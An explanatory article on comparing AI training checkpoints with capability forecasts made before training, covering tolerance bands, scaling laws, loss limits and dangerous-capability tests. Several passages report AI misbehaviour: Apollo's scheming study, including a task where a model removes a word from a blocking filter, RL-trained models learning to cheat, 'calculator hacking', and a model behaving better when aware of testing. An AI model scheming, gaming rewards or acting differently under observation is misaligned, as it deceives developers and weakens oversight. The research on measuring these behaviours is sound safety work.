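# Checking AI training checkpoints against capability forecasts made before training

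## The check and the ideas behind it

Training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes weeks or months, and until it ends nobody can be sure what the finished model will be able to do. Developers can, however, do a simple check during training by comparing the model's test scores with a forecast. Before training starts, the developer writes down what the model should score at certain points and how close to the forecast is close enough. When the model reaches one of those points, the developer tests it and checks whether the score is within that range.

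Suppose a developer is worried about hacking, and its staff forecast that the model will solve 31% of a set of computer-security tasks halfway through the planned computation. They count a miss of up to 4 percentage points either way as ordinary error. Someone has to look into a larger miss, and if it exceeds 8 points, training stops until staff have worked through a list of steps they agreed on earlier. Halfway through, the model solves 43%, which is 12 points above the forecast, so training stops. Staff rerun the test to check for mistakes, draw up a new forecast for the rest of the run, and bring forward security measures they had planned for the next model.

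The forecast of 31% is the *projection*, and the range around it is the *tolerance band*. The 12-point difference is the *residual*, the measured score minus the projected one. The line at 4 points is the *warning limit*, and the line at 8 is the *action limit*. These numbers are invented. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a numeric band of this kind, although developers and governments have described several of the other parts of the check.

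A "pre-training projection" is a forecast that the developer makes before any training starts. The term is easy to misread because "pretraining" is also the name of one stage of training. The forecast can cover the whole run, including everything after that stage.

### The terms

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights during training, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes. Each copy is called a *checkpoint*, and engineers can load and test it much as they would a finished model.

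In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. In the *reinforcement learning (RL) stage* that follows, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good answers. Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also uses RL to train its models to reason at length before they answer.

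*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.4 would have a loss of about 0.92. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2.5, as if the model were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better predictions.

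Loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, as Kaplan notes, but it leaves out the RL stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. Their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from RL. A developer that forecast only to the end of pretraining would have had no reason to expect that gain.

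A *scaling law* is a formula that relates loss, or sometimes a test score, to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Developers fit the formula to small runs and use it to predict the result of a larger one. Even good predictions of test scores miss by a few points. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), the average error was 4 points. Without a band around the forecast, almost every checkpoint would look like a surprise.

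Raw computation is an imperfect measure of a training run's size because methods improve. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, a run that uses it is equivalent to a run with the old algorithm and twice the computation. *Effective compute* is computation adjusted for such improvements.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. It can change a score more than moving to a new generation of models does. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in a security test. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If a developer forecasts with one set of tools and measures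 with another, the residual may come entirely from the difference in tools.

A *danger threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has one for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, covers twelve company policies, nine of which include such thresholds. Most companies describe these thresholds in words rather than test scores, so someone still has to decide what score would show that a model has reached one.

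### Catching faults, and getting early warning

One purpose of the check is to catch problems with the run or the forecast before the developer has spent all the money for training. A score far below the projection might come from damaged data or a bug in the training code, or the run might be fine and the forecast based on a bad formula. A score far above the projection should also be investigated, since the model may have seen the test questions during training.

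The other purpose is safety, where it matters whether the model is more or less capable than forecast. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer schedules them according to how capable it expects the model to be. If the model exceeds the forecast, the safeguards won't be ready in time, and the schedule can already be too slow well before the model is dangerous.

It might seem that a danger threshold already takes care of this. To see why it doesn't, go back to the developer with the security tasks, and suppose that its danger threshold is a score of 60%. The forecast puts the finished model at 47%, so nobody has hurried to build the safeguards that the policy requires at 60%. Here is what happens if the developer tests every quarter of the run and carries on regardless:

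| Share of planned computation | Projected score | Measured score | Residual | Danger threshold (60%) | Tolerance band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 22% | +2 | Not reached | Inside the warning limit |
| 50% | 31% | 43% | +12 | Not reached | Beyond the action limit |
| 75% | 40% | 61% | +21 | Reached | Beyond the action limit |

A developer that looked only at the threshold would have no reason to act at the halfway point, because 43 is less than 60. By the next checkpoint, its model would be above the threshold but protected by security chosen for a much weaker one. The threshold is still needed to mark where the policy requires safeguards, but it doesn't distinguish a model that is on schedule from one that is about to cross it.

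One fix is to add a lower line and start preparing when a model reaches it. Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found this "safety buffer" in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. In the example, the halfway score would have reached a lower line at 40% but not one at 45%. The right distance between the two lines depends on how fast the model is improving, so choosing it still requires a forecast.

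The speed can also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines losses that OpenAI published for 13 models. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year; after a break in the trend in February, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A buffer of 0.05 would have given more than two years' notice at the old rate, but gives less than four months' at the new one. These figures compare successive models rather than checkpoints within a run. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. If the break is real, it would also have made any projection that relied on the older trend wrong, but a developer checking its projections would have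 seen repeated misses.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a more basic objection, which applies to projections as well as buffers. Nothing guarantees that milder abilities will appear before dangerous ones and serve as a warning, as developers hope. Both might appear together, or the dangerous ability might arrive between two scheduled tests. A low score also does not establish that a model lacks an ability, because better elicitation can always turn a failure into a success. A score inside the band is therefore a reason to keep trusting the forecast, but only weak evidence that the model is safe. The case for the check is that it sometimes provides a warning when a threshold would not.

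### Where the idea came from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early example. Partly because a run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to tune by trial and error, OpenAI built training methods that behave predictably at many model sizes. It used models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation to predict some aspects of GPT-4.

It began with loss, measured on the company's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula

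*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *L* is the final loss and *C* is the computation used. The constant *b* is negative, so loss falls as computation grows, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. If *b* were −0.05, for instance, 10,000 times more computation would shrink the removable part to about 63% of its former size. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the run had started, although without using any partial results, so strictly speaking it was not a forecast made before training.

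OpenAI then tried to predict a measure closer to an ability people care about, the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power of computation *C*, as α*C*⁻ᵏ. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception, oddly, was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

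OpenAI acknowledged that this did not work for everything. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have forecast a poor score. OpenAI also did not state how large a miss would have counted as a failure, and it tested its predictions against the finished model rather than against checkpoints. For later models, it aimed to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped that this would become a common goal in the field.

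Seven months later, on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of safety practices for the leading developers. Before training, developers would test earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous capabilities grow with size. During pretraining and later fine-tuning, they would test the new model, partly to "identify inaccuracies in pretraining predictions". The government suggested running these tests at "various pre-specified checkpoints". Developers could use the results to help decide whether to pause or adjust the run.

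The government also described what developers could report to the authorities. Before training, they could report the dangerous capabilities they predicted, along with evidence from small models that the full run would not be unacceptably risky. During training, they could report test results from each checkpoint, with details of any dangerous capabilities that had emerged "and whether these were expected". This last item amounts to the check, because developers can only report whether a capability was expected if they recorded a forecast beforehand. However, the document contains no band and no method for making the forecast. It was also not binding, as the government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

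OpenAI does not appear to have published registered capability predictions for any large run since GPT-4, and has mostly published measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the losses that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed. He anticipates "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but attaches no test score to that range. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People at OpenAI have said something similar in a friendlier tone. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, one speaker in a discussion of that model called the loss predictable and said that the intelligence gained from lowering it comes in "amazing, mysterious ways".

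The closest thing to a follow-up is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways after its public release. They preregistered their hypotheses and froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in 11 of the 20 categories, but not overall. The worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attributed this mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product.

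## Choosing what to predict

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss very accurately, but its forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. Some quantities are much easier to predict than others, so a developer's first decision is what to forecast.

Ideally, the developer could predict the quantity before training and it would closely track the harm people worry about. It would also keep changing late in the run and be hard to manipulate. No measure in use does well on all four counts:

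| Measure | Can developers forecast it? | Does it track risk? | Does it still move late in a run? | How easily can people game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Very well | Weakly | Not after pretraining ends | Easily, and at little cost |
| Score on one benchmark | Within a few points at best | Depends on the benchmark | Not once it nears 100% | Easily, by training on similar questions |
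| Capability index or time horizon | Roughly, until the trend breaks | Moderately | Yes, if it includes hard enough tasks | Hard to lower without harming the product |
| Test of a dangerous capability | Poorly | Closely | Yes, sometimes after a long stretch near zero | Easily, by testing half-heartedly |

The second and third columns run in opposite directions. Developers can forecast loss best, and it is the least informative about danger.

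### Pretraining loss

Loss follows scaling laws closely, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, calls these laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning. Loss falls smoothly partly because it is an average over a great many tokens, so every small improvement in the model's guesses lowers it.

Most tasks that people care about give no partial credit. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and its loss on each step is 0.105, which means it gets each step right 90% of the time. It will finish the task about 12% of the time. If the loss per step halves, it will finish 35% of the time, and if the loss halves again, 59%. So even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a developer can't predict the success rate without also knowing how many steps the task has and how much each one depends on the skills that the loss measures.

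The RL stage further weakens the connection between pretraining loss and benchmark scores. To show this, Kaplan compared pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from two reports on his post: *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, by Faisal (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so their losses are not comparable.

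| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Besides the gap between GPT-4o and o3 that Lorica pointed out, the table contains a reversal. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, which should make it the stronger model, but it scores 12 points less. The three Claude models gained more than 10 points while their loss stayed the same. 机器之心's figures show a smaller reversal among Anthropic's recent models. An unreleased model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

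Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A developer deciding whether its safeguards are strong enough needs an upper bound.

Loss per token also can't be compared directly between models that split text into tokens differently. A model that uses more tokens per word will have a lower loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 130, and both have a total loss of 91 on it, the first has a loss of 0.91 per token and the second 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this makes Anthropic's models look better than OpenAI's in a naive comparison. The same thing can happen within one company. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the change in how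 its models split text that came with GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes the problem.

### Benchmark scores

A score on a single benchmark is closer than loss to something people care about, such as whether a model can fix bugs or answer questions about virology, but it is harder to forecast. The model-ladder study had errors of about 4 points under fairly favourable conditions, with known benchmarks and no RL stage.

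Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, so the same gain in ability can change the score a lot in the middle of the range and almost not at all at the ends. On a standard logistic curve, a gain that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. If a developer projects 95% for the halfway checkpoint, the test can barely show whether the model is better than forecast. A test so hard that every checkpoint will score zero can't show differences in ability either. If the forecast puts most checkpoints between about 20% and 80%, the test can reveal errors in either direction.

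A benchmark is easy to game because developers can train on its questions or very similar ones. This can also happen by accident when the questions are on the internet. The score then rises more than the model's ability does. Private questions help, but a developer that uses the same private test to make many training decisions will slowly fit the model to that test too.

### Capability indices and time horizons

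An index gets around the problem of worn-out tests by combining many of them. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the Epoch index and Anthropic's version both use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common form of it, a model with capability *C* gets an expected score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *s* is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known scores. Because this puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, the developer can estimate *C* from whichever benchmarks it has run, and can add harder ones as the old ones fill up. The index can therefore keep moving through the RL stage, when the pretraining loss is already fixed.

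Forecasting an index usually means extending a trend, and the trend can change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that the index scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Extending either company's old trend when its speedup began would have predicted only about half of the gain that followed. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, a developer about to change its RL methods should put little trust in its past trend.

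Forecasters cannot simply convert a loss forecast into an index forecast. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, but 机器之心, citing METR's analysis, notes that growth in the index scores did not speed up as much.

An index also hides changes in individual skills, so a model could match its overall forecast and still be far more dangerous than forecast in one area. In a plain average of 40 tests, a 30-point jump on the only hacking test raises the average by 0.75 points, which would be well inside most tolerance bands. Item response theory weights the tests differently but has the same weakness.

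Time horizons are a related measure, which METR made popular. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Time horizons are easier to connect to risk than index scores, since a model that can work alone for days could do more harm unsupervised than one that loses track of its task after ten minutes. But building long tasks and timing people on them is slow and expensive. Once a model can do nearly all of the tasks in the set, its measured horizon is mostly guesswork.

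### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The most direct approach is to test for the dangerous ability itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. This is close to what danger thresholds are meant to address, but recruiting new novices for every checkpoint is impractical. Automated tests cost less, but any of them can make a model look safer than it is if testers fail to draw out its full ability.

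Evaluators have often tried to get earlier notice of a dangerous capability from *precursor tests*, which measure abilities it seems to require. If scores on these tests rise first and predictably, a developer can forecast them instead of the dangerous capability. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks whether this worked for scheming, in which a model deceives or undermines its developers or users to pursue its own goal.

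Apollo, which tests AI models for this kind of behaviour, built two sets of precursor tests in May 2024. In one, the model had to reason about itself. For example, one task was to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was blocking the word, and remove it from the filter's list. In the other set, the model had to keep track of what somebody else knew. For example, it had to order party supplies without letting the user find out the sex of their baby. Seven months later Apollo published direct tests, in which models discovered that their goals conflicted with those of their developers or users. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the harder versions gave fewer hints. For the comparison, Apollo ran 22 models through every test 100 times.

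Apollo first looked for a pair of scores that would have worked as an alarm, so that no model below the first score on the precursors would exceed the second on scheming. It tried 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the statement was almost trivially true, and many of the more useful pairs missed models that schemed. Straight-line predictions of the scheming scores also did badly. The easy precursors were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or even misleading, probably because they depended on a single odd insight that very capable models also missed. Apollo judged the reliability "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions, and a real forecast would have been worse because it would have lacked Apollo's hindsight.

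In the same paper, precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with the models' general ability, while scheming scores had a correlation of 0.412, which was not statistically significant. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a straight-line fit, general ability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores and one-sixth of the variation in scheming scores. A developer with an excellent forecast of general ability could therefore have made a decent forecast of the precursors, but would still have known little about scheming.

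This was a small study that Apollo Research describes as less rigorous than a paper. Scheming may also be unusually hard to predict, because the test results depend partly on whether a model is inclined to scheme, as well as on whether it can. Precursors might be better predictors of hacking or biology abilities. Still, Apollo's advice to measure the ability of interest directly wherever possible seems right, even though the direct score will be harder to forecast.

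### The argument over loss limits

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about which of these measures to use to limit AI development. They were discussing limits that several companies would share, but many of the arguments also apply to comparing one company's model with its own forecast.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. One argument for his proposal is that loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do, and is available before the RL stage begins. Pachocki also doesn't know what the next capabilities will be, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". Benchmarks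 can't solve that problem, but a drop in loss can at least be a sign that new capabilities may be coming.

Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he thinks loss is a better guide to capability than the amount of computation used in training. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's and New York's laws on advanced AI apply, because better algorithms have greatly reduced the computation needed. But he has three objections to a limit on loss, which 机器之心 describes in detail.

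A limit on loss has two problems. Loss doesn't capture the capability a model gains from RL, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also game the limit. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or by training partly on something other than next-token prediction, and the finished product might be just as good. Customers don't choose a model for its loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. To lower an index score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

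Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier RL, which could be more dangerous. Any flaw in how RL rewards a model can teach it to cheat, and Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments. As evidence, he cites four recent Claude models that went through post-training together. The larger the pretrained model, the less it misbehaved in automated audits, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But there were only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also concedes a point in Pachocki's favor, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

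In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a simple rule against training models with lower loss for at least the next few months. The group thinks the rule would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. One worry is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and progress would jump if the limit were lifted or someone stole the work. Another is that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The group also points out that perplexity can misrepresent capability, since a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler versions might get past them.

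They also list four weaknesses that Pachocki had named himself, including that loss is hard to compare across companies, leaves out progress after pretraining, and isn't tied to tests anyone can act on. The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested, since Pachocki never proposed using loss alone and Kaplan wants to keep it as an early warning. Kaplan would add a capability index measured after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

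Some of these objections don't apply to a developer checking its own forecasts. It doesn't need to compare itself with other companies, and a forecast doesn't cause unused algorithms to accumulate. Gaming takes a different form, since staff who want to avoid a halt would want the loss to match the forecast rather than look bad. They could make it match by choosing a convenient time to measure or a convenient text to measure on. Writing those choices down before training removes most of the temptation. The RL problem still applies in full, and it is reason enough not to rely on loss alone.

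### A set of measures to project

No single measure will do, but a long list has its own cost, because with enough forecasts some will miss by chance at every checkpoint. Four kinds of measure cover most of what matters:

- Pretraining loss per character, on private text that the developer fixes in advance. It is cheap enough to measure at every pretraining checkpoint, and the forecast is precise enough for a small miss to mean something. It is the best of the four for catching bugs and bad data.
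- A capability index, measured after a standard amount of RL and with the same tools each time. This picks up the gains that loss leaves out. The developer should also keep the scores on the separate benchmarks, so that a jump in one area doesn't vanish into the total.
- A direct test for each danger threshold that the model might plausibly approach, with tasks hard enough to leave room above the projected score. The forecasts will be rough and the bands wide, but these are the only scores that bear directly on whether the planned safeguards are enough.
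- A test of whether the model can evade monitoring. Pachocki and Kaplan both worry about this ability, and a model that has it could make the other results less trustworthy.

Kaplan's remaining suggestion is to track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of AI research that AI itself carries out. This share describes a company rather than a checkpoint, so it can't be measured by testing a model halfway through a run. It still belongs alongside this set because when it is rising quickly, methods are probably changing quickly too, and forecasts based on last year's models deserve less confidence.

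## Projecting the finished model's scores before training

Developers usually forecast a test score by first forecasting the model's loss. They train a set of small models, which researchers call a *ladder*, and fit a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of its training data. They also fit a curve that converts loss to a test score. Then they put the planned model's size and amount of data into the formula and use the curve to convert the predicted loss to a score.

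### From a ladder to a score

Bhagia and colleagues, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models in this way. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights), and trained each size on four different amounts of text. They wanted to predict the scores of two much larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, that had the same basic design and mixture of training data. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the computation used to train the two large ones.

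The formula for the loss is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from the model being too small, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from having too little data. The developer picks the five constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* that best match the losses of the ladder models. This is why each size needs several amounts of data. If *D* always rose in step with *N*, the fit could hardly tell the two terms apart.

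*L* can be the loss on general text, but Bhagia and colleagues mostly used the loss on the correct answers to the test questions. They converted it to a score with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

score = *g* + (*h* − *g*) / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *g* is the score a model would get by guessing, *h* is the highest possible score, *L*₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between *g* and *h*, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

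This example uses invented constants, with *N* in billions of parameters and *D* in billions of tokens. The ladder gives *E* = 0.40, *A* = 0.20, *B* = 0.90 and *a* = *b* = 0.3. The test has four options per question, so *g* is 25%, and *h* is 100%. The fitted curve has *k* = 6 and *L*₀ = 0.75. The table shows three of the ladder models and the planned model.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total loss | Score |
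|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0.25 billion | 5 billion | 0.303 | 0.555 | 1.258 | 28% |
| Ladder | 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 0.246 | 0.451 | 1.097 | 33% |
| Ladder | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.200 | 0.366 | 0.966 | 41% |
| Planned | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.100 | 0.184 | 0.684 | 70% |

Training computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the planned model uses 100 times as much as the largest ladder model in the table. Its projected score is 70%, but it would score about 66.5% if *E* were really 0.43.

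An error like that is easy to make, because every ladder model's loss is far above *E*. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs each, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of *E* varied widely, so their forecasts diverged at larger sizes. The same problem came up when they compared two ways of arranging a model's layers. The design that did worse in their experiments was forecast to overtake the other eventually if each had its own *E*, but not if both shared one.

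They also found that small models need far more tuning than most researchers give them, where tuning means trying different training settings, such as how much each step changes the weights. With 4 settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Bigger models are less sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning raises the loss of the smallest models most. That would tend to make the loss curve look too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

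### How far off the ladder was

Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts came within 2 points of the actual scores on four of their eight tests, for both target models. These four included MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage. The average error over all eight tests was about 4 points, so the forecasts for the other four must have missed by more than 6 points on average. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, where they were off by about 17% of the actual score.

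The forecasts extrapolated to two targets that used roughly 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest ladder run, which used about 2 × 10²¹ operations. But the team had left out two well-known tests because their results were too noisy, so the averages cover tests that already looked predictable.

Judging a method by its final score alone can be misleading. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that they left out, the forecast for the smaller target missed the loss by 11% but the score by less than 2%, apparently because the errors in the two steps cancelled out.

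Some of the bad forecasts were foreseeable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each test's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a large ladder model. Across ten tests, this noise correlated at 0.82 with the error in converting loss to score for the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer can make the same measurement before the big run and put less trust in forecasts for the noisy tests.

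### Going straight from computation to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss. Working at Apple, they propose

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵃ

where *Q* is the score, *C* is the training computation, and *A* and *a* are constants for each test (not the ones in the loss formula). This closely resembles the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming score. For example, if a model scores 20% and *a* is 0.2, ten times more computation should raise the score to 36%, and a hundred times more should raise it to 53%.

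A model can get some questions right on a multiple-choice test by guessing. Krajewski and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a four-option test, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.2.

They tested the formula on twelve benchmarks. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of held-out runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on maths word problems. In a comparison on their own models, the one-step formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They think the two-step method does worse because converting the loss to a score amplifies any error in the predicted loss.

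Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. Their one-step predictions were off by an average of over 30 points. The comparison isn't fair, because they extrapolated across an 80- to 200-fold increase in computation and Krajewski's team across less than a 7-fold increase. Nobody seems to have tested both methods with the same formulas, models and extrapolation distance. Since a ladder supplies the data for either method, a developer can run both with almost no extra computation. If the two forecasts differ by 10 points, a claimed margin of error of 2 points would be hard to defend.

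Both methods depend on keeping the training recipe fixed, so a developer that changes its data mixture needs a new ladder. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, the formula still fitted general-knowledge tests, but scores on code and maths stayed at chance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that models with the same loss can be expected to have the same abilities only if they were trained on the same data.

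### Why some scores resist prediction

Averages over many tests are easier to predict than single tests. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that relates loss to average performance, but leaves individual tasks for later work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. As loss fell, scores on other tasks got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no trend.

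Scores on the same test can follow different patterns in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another group's. The two groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar in loss. The 39% therefore depends partly on how a study is run, and better methods might raise it. But a developer can't assume that scores on a test will scale smoothly just because they did in another study.

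To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change with scale, as well as the probability of the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 4% but the wrong one 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though its probability for the correct answer is twice as high.

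Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters, using five families of models and a dozen benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Giving partial credit for confidence did not restore the correlation, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. They suggest forecasting those probabilities too, which might be possible because they tend to rise and fall with the probability of the correct answer.

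Sudden jumps in ability are a bigger worry for safety. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called *emergent* abilities, on which models score near chance until they reach a certain size and then improve quickly. If dangerous abilities emerge like this, testing a ladder of small models won't reveal them.

Critics replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the test. In the 20-step task from earlier, for example, the success rate climbs steeply while the model improves steadily at each step. Small tests can hide progress too. A model with a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 61% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, and it would then look as if it had no ability. On this view, the ability was already growing before the jump, and a finer measure would have shown it.

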